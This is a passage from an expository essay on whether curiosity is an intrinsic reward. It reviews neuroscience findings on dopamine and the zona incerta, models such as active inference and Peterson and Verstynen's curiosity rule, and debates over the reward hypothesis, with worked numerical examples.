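This is close to what the intrinsic-reward account predicts, but the neurons could be responding to something that accompanies information. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* describes a rival explanation from Iigaya and colleagues. On their view, a surprising cue intensifies the pleasure of looking forward to a win, or the dread of a loss. An uninformative cue contains no news, so it can't do this. Neurons that signalled the pleasure of anticipation would therefore seem to signal information, even if information had no value of its own. The paper's own recordings of electrical activity from people's scalps were consistent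 with both explanations.

*The value of what's to come* reports that activity in the human midbrain matched a model based on the pleasure of anticipation, which makes the rival explanation more plausible. As in the experiments on behaviour, bad outcomes would better distinguish the two explanations, because only a neuron that signals the value of information should become more active when a cue indicates that the size of a loss will be revealed.

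### Searching for novelty without dopamine

Ogasawara and colleagues recorded from neurons in the monkeys that looked sooner at patterns leading to new pictures. Three of the monkeys also did a task where they chose between a new and a familiar picture, and all three preferred the new one. Since the juice was always the same, a neuron that signals only juice should respond equally to both kinds of pattern. A neuron that also treats novelty as a reward should respond more to the pattern that leads to a new picture.

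To identify neurons that signal reward, the researchers sometimes gave the monkeys unexpected juice between trials or showed them a cue that meant no juice. The table gives the number of neurons that reliably responded more to one kind of event than to the other.

| Region | Neurons recorded | More active for novelty | More active for familiarity | More active for unexpected juice | More active for the no-juice cue |
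|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zona incerta | 103 | 22 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Lateral habenula | 158 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 81 |
| Probable dopamine neurons | 32 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 2 |

The zona incerta is a small region beneath the thalamus with strong connections to the superior colliculus, which controls eye movements. Many of its neurons became more active just before a monkey looked at a pattern that led to a new picture. They responded mainly when the pattern was on the side opposite the recorded half of the brain.

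The researchers then silenced the region with an injected drug in 11 sessions with two monkeys. The monkeys' bias towards novelty fell for patterns on the side opposite the injection, but did not fall reliably for patterns on the same side or in 17 sessions without the drug. Drowsiness or a general loss of motivation should have affected both sides, so this is good evidence that the zona incerta contributes to looking for new pictures.

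Weak electrical stimulation of the region made the monkeys look sooner at patterns on the opposite side, but stimulation just above or below it did not. This result is less informative, because a region can speed up eye movements without making a monkey want to see anything new.

The researchers also recorded thousands of neurons in 17 other areas to find where the zona incerta might get its signal. The best candidate was an area near the front of the temporal lobe that helps monkeys recognize and remember objects. Only about 7% of its neurons both predicted new pictures and responded to them, but this was the highest proportion of any area. The signals appeared there earlier than in the zona incerta, and the two areas are connected. The temporal lobe may therefore detect that a familiar pattern leads to something new, and the zona incerta may turn this signal into an eye movement.

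In *Neuronal mechanisms of novelty seeking*, an early version of their paper, Ogasawara and colleagues also gave monkeys a task in which they sought advance information about their reward. Other experiments had found that this task activates dopamine and habenula neurons. The monkeys strongly preferred information and responded faster to get it, but the zona incerta did not show the activity it had shown with new pictures. Wanting to see something new and wanting to know about a coming reward may therefore depend on different circuits, though both are commonly called curiosity.

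### How strong is the evidence against dopamine?

Dopamine neurons do respond to new objects when monkeys still have to learn how much juice the objects bring. We would expect this if dopamine carried an optimistic estimate of reward, which would apply to a new object that might bring juice but not to a picture that never affects the juice. But the prospect of juice doesn't explain well why the monkeys kept looking for new pictures, so they may have valued novelty in a way that these dopamine neurons did not signal.

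However, the evidence that dopamine neurons lack a novelty response is weaker than the evidence that zona incerta neurons have one. Ogasawara and colleagues recorded only 32 probable dopamine neurons, all in the substantia nigra, and 19 of these responded to at least one event in the task. They did not record from the ventral tegmental area, which contains the other main group of dopamine neurons in the midbrain.

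A new picture may also be worth much less than juice. If it is worth 0.2 of the juice and the two kinds of pattern are equally likely, then, ignoring the discount, the prediction error is +0.1 for the pattern that leads to a new picture and −0.1 for the other, compared with +1 for unexpected juice. A small sample could easily miss such a difference. The habenula sample was larger, and its neurons did not respond differently to novelty on average. Twelve of them were less active for novelty, as habenula neurons usually are for reward, but about four would be expected by chance.

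The zona incerta also seems to matter for exploration in mice. Ahmadlou and colleagues (2021), in *A cell type-specific cortico-subcortical brain circuit for investigatory and novelty-seeking behavior*, found that inhibitory neurons in its middle part respond to arousal from new objects and other mice. They also influence whether a mouse approaches a new object. Sharma, Badenhorst and colleagues (2024), in *Inhibitory medial zona incerta pathway drives exploratory behavior*, traced a connection from this part to a brainstem region that regulates walking, and found that the connection promotes exploration.

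But the zona incerta may have a more general role in movement. *Zona incerta distributes a broad movement signal that modulates behavior* reports that inhibitory neurons in the mouse zona incerta responded both when mice explored and when they moved towards a goal. If these neurons make all movement more likely, they could increase exploration without any special connection to novelty. This explanation is less convincing for the monkey results, because the monkeys also moved their eyes faster for advance information, but the zona incerta did not show comparable activity when they did.

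The zona incerta is also not entirely separate from dopamine. Wilt, Magnard and colleagues (2025), in *Zona incerta*, describe it as a mixture of several cell types, with dopamine neurons in its front part. But the monkeys' novelty neurons were mostly towards the back.

### Does more dopamine make people more curious?

If dopamine makes information valuable, raising it might make people want more information. In *A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking*, Vellani, de Vries and colleagues (2020) gave people either a placebo or L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine. They analysed data from 232 people, half of whom had taken the drug. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had taken which.

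Participants invested in a simulated stock market. On each of 200 trials, they saw the market rise or fall, which gave them a rough idea of how their own shares had done. They could then offer up to 99 pence to see the exact value of their shares, or to avoid seeing it. They could not use the information to change their investments.

L-DOPA did not make people seek more information overall. Those on the drug offered money for information on an average of 73 trials, compared with 71 for those on the placebo. But the drug changed how they responded to good and bad news. People on the placebo valued information about 1.9 pence more when the market rose than when it fell. On L-DOPA, the difference was about 0.4 pence, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the change involved losses. As the expected loss grew, people on L-DOPA offered more to learn about it, while those on the placebo did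 not.

The drug had no detectable effect on how much people expected to gain or lose. Vellani and colleagues suggest it may have made them less pessimistic about how bad news would feel, perhaps by interfering with the brief falls in dopamine that signal disappointment. If so, dopamine affected people's feelings about the answer more than their curiosity.

This is evidence against the simple idea that more dopamine means more curiosity, but it doesn't refute Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka's interpretation. The neurons they recorded signalled information briefly, at particular moments, whereas L-DOPA raises dopamine for an hour or more and can't reproduce that timing. The drug may also have had a small overall effect, since the results are compatible with anything from a 7.5 pence decrease in the average offer to a 2.3 pence increase. The evidence that the drug changed the response to good and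 bad news is modest, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

### What brain activity reveals about reward

Much of the evidence for a shared system is that novelty or information activates the same brain region as juice or money. The strength of this evidence depends on how often other things activate that region. Suppose a region responds in 80% of experiments with a reward and 40% of experiments without one. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that new pictures are rewarding should raise this to 67% after seeing the region respond to them. If the region responded in only 5% of experiments without a reward, they should raise it to 94%.

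Dopamine neurons do not respond only to rewards. In *Two types of dopamine neuron distinctly convey positive and negative motivational signals*, Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2009) recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that were expecting either a drink or a puff of air to the face. Only some of the neurons behaved as if they signalled value, with more activity for a cue that predicted a drink and less for one that predicted an air puff. The review *Dopamine in motivational control* (Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and Hikosaka, 2010) adds that dopamine neurons respond to unpleasant and alerting events. In mice, dopamine can signal that a new object is a threat.

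Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by testing the same neuron with several events. A neuron is unlikely to be signalling alarm if it responds to unexpected juice, does not respond to expected juice and becomes less active when expected juice does not arrive. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka's result is therefore more convincing than the scans, which found overlapping activity but could not show that the same neurons were responsible.

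### Can separate circuits both signal rewards?

Novelty could still be a reward even if the brain processed it in separate circuits from other rewards. Hunger and thirst depend on different signals from the body, but food and water are both rewards. An artificial agent can likewise use one program to calculate a novelty bonus and another to count points, then add the results.

*Seeking motivation and reward* (Kesner, Calva and Ikemoto, 2022) defines a reward as anything that starts and reinforces approach. New things can meet this definition no matter which neurons respond to them. The behavioural tests of the intrinsic-reward account don't depend on a particular circuit either.

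Separate circuits would count against the narrower claim that the brain adds the value of novelty to the value of juice and dopamine neurons then signal a single prediction error for the total. If the circuits are separate, an injury or a drug could also remove an animal's interest in novelty without affecting its interest in food. Ogasawara and colleagues' injections did not test this fully, because every trial offered the same juice. Silencing the zona incerta might also have made the monkeys less interested in getting a larger drink.

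A better experiment would measure how much juice monkeys would give up to see a new picture, before and after an injection that silences the zona incerta. If the injection made them unwilling to give up any juice, but did not change how they chose between larger and smaller drinks, the region would contribute to a value that monkeys weigh against juice. The intrinsic-reward account could then be right even if dopamine neurons did not respond to novelty. If the monkeys still gave up as much juice as before but looked at the new pictures more slowly, the zona incerta would help move their eyes without affecting how much they wanted to see something new.

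## Could curiosity work without a reward signal?

A circuit can turn a monkey's eyes towards new pictures without assigning them any value. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg gave simple examples of approach without value in his book *Vehicles* (1984). His imaginary vehicles have two light sensors at the front, wired to motors that each drive one of two wheels. Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so the left sensor reads 0.8 and the right one 0.5. A wire can either set a wheel's speed to the sensor's reading or subtract that reading from a full speed of 1.

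| Wiring | Left wheel | Right wheel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sensor drives the wheel on its own side | 0.8 | 0.5 | Turns away from the lamp |
| Each sensor drives the opposite wheel | 0.5 | 0.8 | Turns towards the lamp and speeds up |
| Each sensor slows the wheel on its own side | 0.2 | 0.5 | Turns towards the lamp and slows down |
| Each sensor slows the opposite wheel | 0.5 | 0.2 | Lingers near the lamp, then turns away |

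Braitenberg called these vehicles fear, aggression, love and explorer, though none of them stores a value or learns anything. A similar vehicle could seek novelty. If its sensors responded to objects instead of light, and responded less to each object the longer it was in view, the vehicle would drive up to new things and leave them once they were familiar.

Unlike the macaques, which learned to press a button to see a puppet, the vehicle has only a reflex, so it would never learn to press a button to see something new.

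### Letting the larger value win

Peterson and Verstynen (2022), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, keep learning and value but give the agent two separate goals, information and reward. They argue that choosing between exploring and collecting known rewards is hard because both usually serve the same goal, and the agent can't tell in advance which will bring more reward. In their proposal, the agent explores only to learn, and it pursues information or reward depending on which has the higher value at the time.

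They define the information value of an observation, E, as how much the observation changes the agent's memory. E is never negative, and it falls if the same observation keeps coming. They also include a boredom threshold, η, so that the agent doesn't explore forever for tiny gains. In the simplest version of the rule, the agent looks only at the last reward it received, R, and the last information value. It seeks reward if

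R ≥ E − η

and explores otherwise. Suppose a bee follows this rule with η = 0.1. The numbers are invented.

| Visit | Information, E | Pollen, R | E − η | What governs the next visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New flower | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Curiosity |
| Another new flower | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Curiosity |
| A third new flower | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Reward |
| Back to the third flower | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.05 | Reward |
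| The third flower, now empty | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 | Curiosity |

The empty flower sends the bee exploring again because it changes what the bee remembers about that flower.

In simulations, an agent with this rule collected as much reward as standard methods or slightly more. It did much better than they did in a task where the best option got worse for the first 20 trials before improving. In that task, the other methods, which relied at least partly on reward to guide exploration, scored little better than chance.

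Peterson and Verstynen accept that information value is an intrinsic reward if "reward" means anything that motivates behaviour. They add that information and reward are not interchangeable, because a rat that shares a potato chip has less left, while a student who shares an idea still has all of it. This difference is real, but it doesn't affect how an agent chooses between food and ideas. In their simulations of simple choices, information value (E) was information gain, which other programmers already use as an intrinsic reward.

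The new part is how the values of reward and information combine. Suppose a monkey can have a full drink worth 1, or a drink worth 0.9 plus information worth 0.2. If it adds the values, it takes the smaller drink with the information, for a total of 1.1. If only the larger value governs its choice, it takes the full drink, because the reward is worth 1 and the information only 0.2. It would give up no juice until the information was worth more than the whole drink, and then it would ignore the juice altogether.

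The available evidence favours adding the value of information to the value of reward. Nagel describes an experiment by Wang and Hayden (2019) in which rhesus monkeys gave up juice for useless information, and gave up more when there was more information to gain. A defender of the rule that predicts a sharp switch could say that the values fluctuate from one choice to the next, which makes the switch look gradual on average.

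Peterson and Verstynen predict that reward should not change how an animal explores, that its exploratory choices should contain no deliberate randomness, and that its behaviour should fall into distinct periods of exploring and collecting. If all three predictions were true, models that simply add an intrinsic reward to the external one would be hard to defend. But an agent whose reward at each step is the larger of these two rewards, instead of their sum, would still behave as the rule requires. Peterson and Verstynen derive the rule from an equation that maximizes this quantity.

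### Active inference

Active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is an attempt to replace reward with expectation. In this theory, an agent has a model that assigns a probability to everything it might observe. It learns by adjusting the model to fit its observations, and it acts to bring about the observations it expects. Its preferences are also expectations. For example, an animal that needs food has a model in which it is usually fed.

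The agent chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy, G. In words, this is minus the information the agent expects to gain, minus how well it expects its observations to match its preferences. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024), in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, give a formula that amounts to

G = −E[D(q(x|o) ‖ q(x))] − E[log p(o)]

Here E[…] is the average over what the agent might observe, not the information value above. The agent's belief about the hidden state of the world, x, is q(x) before an observation o and q(x|o) after it. D is the distance between the two beliefs, the same information gain as before. p(o) represents the agent's preferences and is high for observations it prefers.

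Suppose we represent a rat's preferences as a probability of 0.8 for food and 0.2 for no food. The penalty for each outcome is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, which is 0.32 for food and 2.32 for no food. A familiar place has food 75% of the time, and the rat has nothing more to learn about it. An unfamiliar place is equally likely to always have food or never have it, so one visit gives the rat one bit of information.

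| Place | Cost from preferences | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Unfamiliar | 1.32 | 1 | 0.32 |

The rat tries the unfamiliar place. If it finds food there, G for going back is 0.32, so it stays. If it finds none, G for going back is 2.32, so it returns to the familiar place.

None of this requires a reward signal in the usual sense, but maximizing a suitable reward leads to the same choices. If the external reward for an observation is log p(o) and the intrinsic reward is information gain, their expected sum is −G, so maximizing it minimizes expected free energy, G. According to Tinker and colleagues, Kawahara and colleagues (2022) rewrote expected free energy in this way, with separate terms for curiosity, external reward and a bonus for varied actions. Tinker and colleagues used a version of this curiosity term to train agents in mazes. Unpredictable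 noise misled agents rewarded for prediction errors, but agents rewarded for changes in their beliefs about hidden states resisted it.

Active inference measures both information and preferences in bits, so a theorist doesn't have to choose a weight for curiosity. This seems to restrict the theory in a way that a sum of rewards is not restricted, but the theorist can still choose how strong the preferences are. If the rat's preferences give food a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.8, G becomes 1.67 for the familiar place and 2.33 for the unfamiliar one, and the rat no longer explores. To turn the restriction into a prediction, an experimenter would have to measure the rat's preferences in choices where there is nothing to learn, then use them to predict how much food the rat will give up to learn something.

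Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, went further and let their agent learn its preferences from experience. The agent treats reward as just another observation and comes to prefer whatever it observes often. Suppose four kinds of outcome each start with a count of 1, which gives each a preference of 0.25. If the agent then observes one of them six more times, that outcome's count is 7 out of a total of 10, so its preference rises to 0.7.

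In a grid world with no reward, this agent settled into a small area when the layout stayed the same and continued exploring when the layout kept changing. A preference for the familiar is nearly the opposite of novelty seeking, so the exploration must come from the information-seeking part of G. An agent with intrinsic rewards for both familiarity and information gain could behave the same way.

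### The dark room

If agents try to avoid surprise, why don't they find a dark, silent room and stay there, where nothing unexpected would ever happen? *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* reports that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith is among those who have raised this objection.

Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains the reply by distinguishing how varied an agent's experiences are from how improbable they are under its model. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1/16 at any moment and each of three daylight scenes 5/16. A room that is always dark has no variety, but every moment in it carries 4 bits of surprise. A place where the three daylight scenes alternate at random is more varied, but each scene carries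 only 1.7 bits. The animal should therefore leave the dark room, although *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might be content to stay.

In 2020 the psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone objected that such replies weaken the theory's power to explain, because a theorist can always credit an animal with whatever expectations fit its behaviour. If the animal leaves the dark room, the theorist can say its model gave darkness a low probability, and if it stays, a high one. Calling the behaviour "expected" then only redescribes it, as calling it "rewarding" did.

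The reply also relies on an unusual sense of "expect". In the ordinary sense, a prisoner who has spent ten years in a dark cell expects to wake up there tomorrow, but would still like to leave. Defenders can say that the relevant expectations are inherited and hardly change with experience, but such fixed expectations function as desires.

Experiments on how animals are raised can rule out some versions of this idea. Nagel describes one by Michael Renner (1988) in which some rats grew up with only bedding, food and water, and others also had toys and tunnels. All of them explored a new arena the first time they entered it. If rats learned what to expect only from their surroundings, those raised in dull cages should have preferred dull places. Upbringing did make a difference when the rats had to escape from a noisy remote-controlled car, which only those from the richer cages managed in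 the time allowed.

The information-seeking part of expected free energy answers the objection better. An agent that wants information will leave a dark room, whether or not it dislikes darkness, because there is soon nothing left to learn there. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* likewise distinguishes explaining why agents don't seek out empty surroundings from explaining why they actively explore. But an agent whose intrinsic reward is information gain would leave the room for the same reason, so the dark room doesn't help decide between the two theories.

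### Is curiosity about a question?

Philosophers have traditionally described curiosity as a desire to know something. A bee circling its hive to learn the landscape would then need some idea of what knowing is, which seems unlikely. The philosopher Peter Carruthers proposed in 2018 that curiosity is instead an attitude towards a question. The bee can have the question "where is the hive?" without thinking about its own mind.

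*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* illustrates the proposal with a female chimpanzee who hears one male threaten another. If the dominant male is threatening an adolescent, her brain quickly settles on the prediction that the dominant male will win, and she pays no more attention. If the second-ranking male is threatening the dominant one, the signals for the two outcomes hold each other back, and her brain settles on neither. She now has a question, "who will win?", and looks up. In a later version, Carruthers added a separate signal for "not known", partly because curiosity often starts almost at once, before the other signals have had time to fail.

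In the later version of Carruthers's account of curiosity, as Nagel explains, learning the answer has to produce a reward signal, because otherwise animals could never discover better ways of satisfying their curiosity.

*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* objects that a question is either answered or not, while curiosity can fade gradually. If a young rat in a new maze were asking "what is around here?", it would have its answer at the first corner. The rat might be asking something more demanding, such as where all the main landmarks are, but this again makes its thoughts implausibly complicated. It is also hard to see how an animal could weigh a question against a danger, as a person does when they want to see what a bear will do but are afraid of it.

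The alternative is a mechanism like Braitenberg's vehicles, but more sophisticated. A signal of ignorance directly triggers urges to look, approach or sniff. The brain then predicts what these actions will lead to and judges how attractive they are, so it can weigh them against other options. As the animal learns, the signal and the urges weaken. On this account, people may look at the aftermath of a car crash, even when they know it will upset them, because resisting the urge is itself unpleasant.

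Learning is still rewarding on this theory, and that reward allows a child to acquire new ways of investigating, such as asking questions aloud. But the theory might be distinguishable from a model with intrinsic reward alone, in which an animal should stop sniffing an object if it never learns anything that way. An inborn urge to sniff could persist as long as the object remained unknown, though adding a reflex to the reward model would let it predict this too.

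### Knowledge as the aim, surprise as the reward

Nagel returns to the older view that curiosity aims at knowledge, and argues that animals can seek knowledge without understanding what it is. She compares curiosity to thirst. Cells in the brain detect changes in salt concentration, but the purpose of thirst is to keep the whole body supplied with water. Similarly, the brain detects surprise, which is the reward that makes the animal investigate, but the purpose of curiosity is to gain knowledge.

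She finds Carruthers's account too passive. A person who has promised not to open a sealed envelope may become more and more curious about it, even though it looks the same on the third day as on the first. Dashiell's hungry rats searched their new bedding even though food was in plain view. An agent that has learned to anticipate surprise could value opening the envelope or searching the bedding before anything surprising happened. But this doesn't explain why curiosity about the envelope should grow over time.

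Nagel's surprise also differs from the surprise in the earlier table of letters. She calls television static unsurprising because viewers have no definite expectations about it, although each image is extremely improbable. One way to make her idea precise is to subtract the surprise the agent expected from the surprise it got. A fair coin toss carries 1 bit of surprise, which is what the agent expects, so the difference is always 0. If the agent is 90% sure of heads, it expects about 0.5 bits, and tails carries 3.3, a difference of 2.8. When the agent's probabilities are correct, the differences average out to 0, so an agent with this reward would gain nothing on average from watching static it already understood.

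This account uses surprise as a reward, so it is itself an intrinsic-reward model, but it adds a claim about what the reward is for. Peterson and Verstynen disagree with that claim because they value any learning, including learning things that are false. They point out that people eagerly seek out fiction and conspiracy theories. On Nagel's view, a convincing falsehood can trigger the reward but defeats its purpose, much as a disease can make someone thirsty even when they have enough water. On both views, a person who believes a false answer may stop looking, so this behaviour doesn't show which view is right.

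### What a novelty score misses

A reader who wants to know who committed a murder is not looking for novelty in general. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, list five properties of what they call specific curiosity, the motive behind Berlyne's specific exploration:

- It leads to actions aimed at one known unknown, something the learner knows it doesn't know.
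- It stops once the learner has the answer.
- Learners deliberately look for things that will make them curious, such as mystery novels.
- It ends if something distracts the learner.
- Over time it builds on what the learner already knows.

In their example, a character in a G. K. Chesterton story notices a splash of dark fluid on a wall, and the next page explains that two clergymen threw soup at it. Suppose a reader had thought of four equally likely explanations, including the thrown soup. The table shows what different intrinsic rewards would give the reader for reading the next page, rereading it, and looking up a number drawn at random from 10,000.

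| Intrinsic reward | Next page | Same page again | Random number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Information gain about anything | 2 bits | 0 | 13.3 bits |
| Information gain about the stain | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |

The count bonus makes rereading the page almost as rewarding as reading it for the first time, and it rewards the random number as much as the answer. A reward for general information gain stops after the first reading, but it makes the random number far more attractive than the stain. Only a reward for information about the reader's own question ranks these options correctly. This is still an intrinsic reward, but it requires the agent to keep track of its current question and drop that question when distracted, which a single measure of novelty cannot do.

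The evidence for these properties is uneven. When researchers put a trivia question by a lift and said the answer was in the stairwell, more people took the stairs, which suggests that people pursue particular answers. Ady and colleagues say that few experiments have tested whether curiosity ends when people get the answer. In one that did, people who saw a blurred picture and then the clear version reported less curiosity afterwards than people who saw only the blurred one. In another, being curious about one trivia question made people more curious about the next, whether or not they had seen the first answer. People may therefore stop being curious about a question once it is answered but still be ready to be curious about another.

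Distraction is harder to study, because offering someone an answer reminds them of the question. People who had failed to solve a puzzle made more effort to get the solution when it was offered immediately than when it was offered 24 hours later. By then, they may have forgotten the puzzle or stopped caring about it.

Ady and colleagues also criticize intrinsic rewards for coming too late, since an agent can be rewarded for seeing something new only after it has seen it. This criticism applies to simple algorithms that send an agent back to wherever it last found novelty, but not to every agent with an intrinsic reward. Familiar cues can acquire value by predicting something new, as the monkeys' familiar patterns seem to have done. An agent that plans can also estimate how much it would learn somewhere before going there.

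Ady and colleagues demonstrated specific curiosity with a reinforcement-learning agent in a grid world. When something makes the agent curious, it heads for a particular target, and it learns to value the places where it becomes curious. This shows that specific curiosity is compatible with learning from value. But Ady and colleagues hand-coded the rule for recognizing a known unknown, and psychologists still disagree about which situations make people curious. Without a theory of which questions people take up, specific curiosity could also become a new label for the behavior rather than an explanation of it.

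Experimenters could avoid this by asking people to state their question first, then offering them a choice between the answer and equally uncertain information on another subject. They would repeat the offer after revealing the answer. A novelty score would rate the two options equally in the first choice if both are equally new. A reward tied to the question predicts that people will strongly prefer the answer at first and have no preference for it once they have seen it.

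## What does reward leave out of goal-directed behaviour?

When a novelty score doesn't capture what a curious reader wants to know, a theorist can replace it with a reward tied to the reader's question. Theorists can do the same for almost any goal. They can assume that a person who keeps a promise that is hard to keep is rewarded for keeping promises, and that a climber is rewarded for reaching summits. Even if this always works, it may explain little about why people and animals have the goals they have.

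### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that we can understand intelligence and abilities such as perception, memory and language as ways to maximize reward. One of their examples is a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To stay fed, it has to recognize good nuts, decide where to hide them, remember where they are and bluff other squirrels that might steal them. Maximizing one simple reward in a complicated forest therefore requires many abilities. This single goal also explains why the squirrel has these abilities and why they work together, which would be harder to explain if each ability had its own goal.

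The best evidence in "Reward is enough" is AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. It received a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and only at the end of the game. In Go it nevertheless discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead. Earlier researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems.

Applied to curiosity, this is the instrumental account on a large scale, in which squirrels explore because explorers find more nuts. Silver and colleagues accept that a designer can produce any behaviour by choosing a reward for it, but they intend a much stronger claim, that abilities arise from rewards that serve some other practical purpose. An agent that learns to explore from external reward alone supports this claim, but one that explores because it gets a bonus for exploring does not. Harlow's monkeys kept opening latches that brought no food,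 which counts against the claim if food was their reward. A defender can add novelty to the monkeys' rewards, but then the reward was chosen to produce exploration.

A reward can also define success without helping an agent achieve it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the points define the task well enough, but an agent that acts at random hardly ever earns any. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes defining a task from guiding an agent towards completing it, and compares the guidance to a trail of breadcrumbs. Curiosity bonuses provide this kind of guidance.

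Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, criticizes another of the examples, a kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness. Silver and colleagues expect such a robot to learn to recognize dirty utensils and to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov points out that it could also destroy the utensils, the pets and the children. A defender can answer that a robot able to do this would still be intelligent, which is all the thesis requires. But the example shows that people who want a clean kitchen also want other things, and wanted them before anyone wrote down a reward.

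### Can one number stand for several aims?

A real squirrel also has to avoid pain and find a mate. Critics of *Reward is enough* object that a single number can't represent all these aims. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, and an agent may always put one aim before another. Adding the aims together with fixed weights also rules out some sensible choices. Suppose an animal can spend its morning in one of three ways.

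| Morning | Food | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Only feeding | 4 | 0 |
| Only exploring | 0 | 4 |
| Some of each | 1.8 | 1.8 |

If food has weight w and information has weight 1 − w, the first two mornings are worth 4w and 4(1 − w). At least one of these is always 2 or more, while the mixed morning is always worth 1.8. So no weights make the mixed morning the best, although an animal that needs both food and information would choose it.

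Defenders of a single reward can use a different formula. If the value of a morning is food multiplied by information, the mixed morning is worth 3.24 and the others are worth nothing. They can also include hunger in the animal's state, so that food counts for more when the animal is hungry. And since an animal can do only one thing at a time, it has to choose between its aims. If it chooses consistently, a single measure of value can describe its choices.

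Separate circuits for pain, hunger and novelty could compete for control of the muscles without any of them calculating a total, even if an observer could summarize the resulting behaviour with one score. Whether the brain keeps these values separate or combines them may affect how quickly an animal adapts. If food suddenly becomes more important, an animal that has learned about food and information separately can change its plans at once, while one that has learned only their combined value has to learn again.

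### What choices reveal about reward

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes some that explain nothing. If every step brings the same reward, c, every policy has the same return:

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

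If every time step gives a reward of c = 0.2 and the discount factor is γ = 0.9, a monkey that opens latches all day and a monkey that sleeps both get a return of 2, which is the maximum possible.

More informative rewards are also easy to find. Suppose a monkey always chooses a new picture over a familiar one when both give the same juice. If the new picture has reward x and the familiar one reward y, the choice is optimal whenever x is at least y. Rewards of 0.2 and 0 fit, which would mean that the monkey approaches novelty, but so do rewards of 0 and −0.2, which would mean that it avoids boredom.

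Ng and Russell chose among the possible rewards by favouring simple ones that are zero in most states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Simple rewards make sense for an engineer who wants a robot to copy a skill, but there is no obvious reason why monkeys would have evolved them.

By watching the same agent in several environments, researchers can in principle work out its reward up to an added constant, provided the environments differ enough and the researchers know how random the agent's choices are. But adding 0.2 to both rewards turns avoidance of boredom into approach to novelty. To tell these apart, an experimenter would need a third option to serve as zero, such as a blank screen. A monkey that approaches novelty should prefer the new picture to the blank screen, while one that only avoids boredom should be indifferent between them.

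### Goals that depend on the past

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of some reward. Abel and colleagues tested it for rewards that depend only on the agent's current state and action, which they call Markov rewards. They imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, who learns to maximize whatever reward she gives him.

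Suppose Bob alternates between two rooms, whatever he does. Each room has a red button and a blue one. Alice wants him to press red in one room and blue in the other, but she doesn't mind which is which. She can choose four rewards: r₁ and b₁ for red and blue in the first room, and r₂ and b₂ in the second. To get what she wants, she needs both r₁ + b₂ and b₁ + r₂ to be larger than both r₁ + r₂ and b₁ + b₂.

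If she managed this, the two good totals would add up to more than the two bad totals. But each pair adds up to r₁ + r₂ + b₁ + b₂, so no rewards will work. For example, if she gives 1 for red in the first room and 1 for blue in the second, Bob gets 2 for red then blue and 1 for pressing the same colour twice. He gets nothing for blue then red, which Alice likes just as much as red then blue.

This example is adapted from Abel and colleagues, who found that such tasks are common. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and checked whether any Markov reward made exactly those policies the best. In nearly every condition, some of the sets had no such reward.

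Curiosity is a goal of this kind, because whether something is new depends on the past. For the rats that alternated between the arms of a T-shaped maze, no fixed pair of rewards can make alternating better than always choosing the better arm. Including memory in the state solves this problem. If Bob remembers which colour he pressed last, Alice can give him a reward of 1 for pressing the other one. A count bonus works the same way, since a visit count records the past.

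Whether novelty is rewarding therefore depends partly on memory. A rat that can't remember which arm of a maze it has visited can't find the other arm rewarding for its novelty, so damage to that memory should remove the rat's preference for the unvisited arm even if it still values novelty.

Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward suits them all. This is another reason to test one reward in several experiments instead of fitting a new one to each.

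### When preferences amount to a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of an agent's preferences for a Markov reward to represent them. They consider preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles that lead to different histories. The preferences have to meet five conditions:

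- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
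- Temporal indifference: putting the same experience, t, before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, whatever the histories are.

The first four come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee that a number, the utility u, can rank whole histories. The reward for each step could then be the rise in utility as the history grows, but calculating it might require a perfect memory of everything that has happened. With the fifth condition, the latest experience is enough:

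u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

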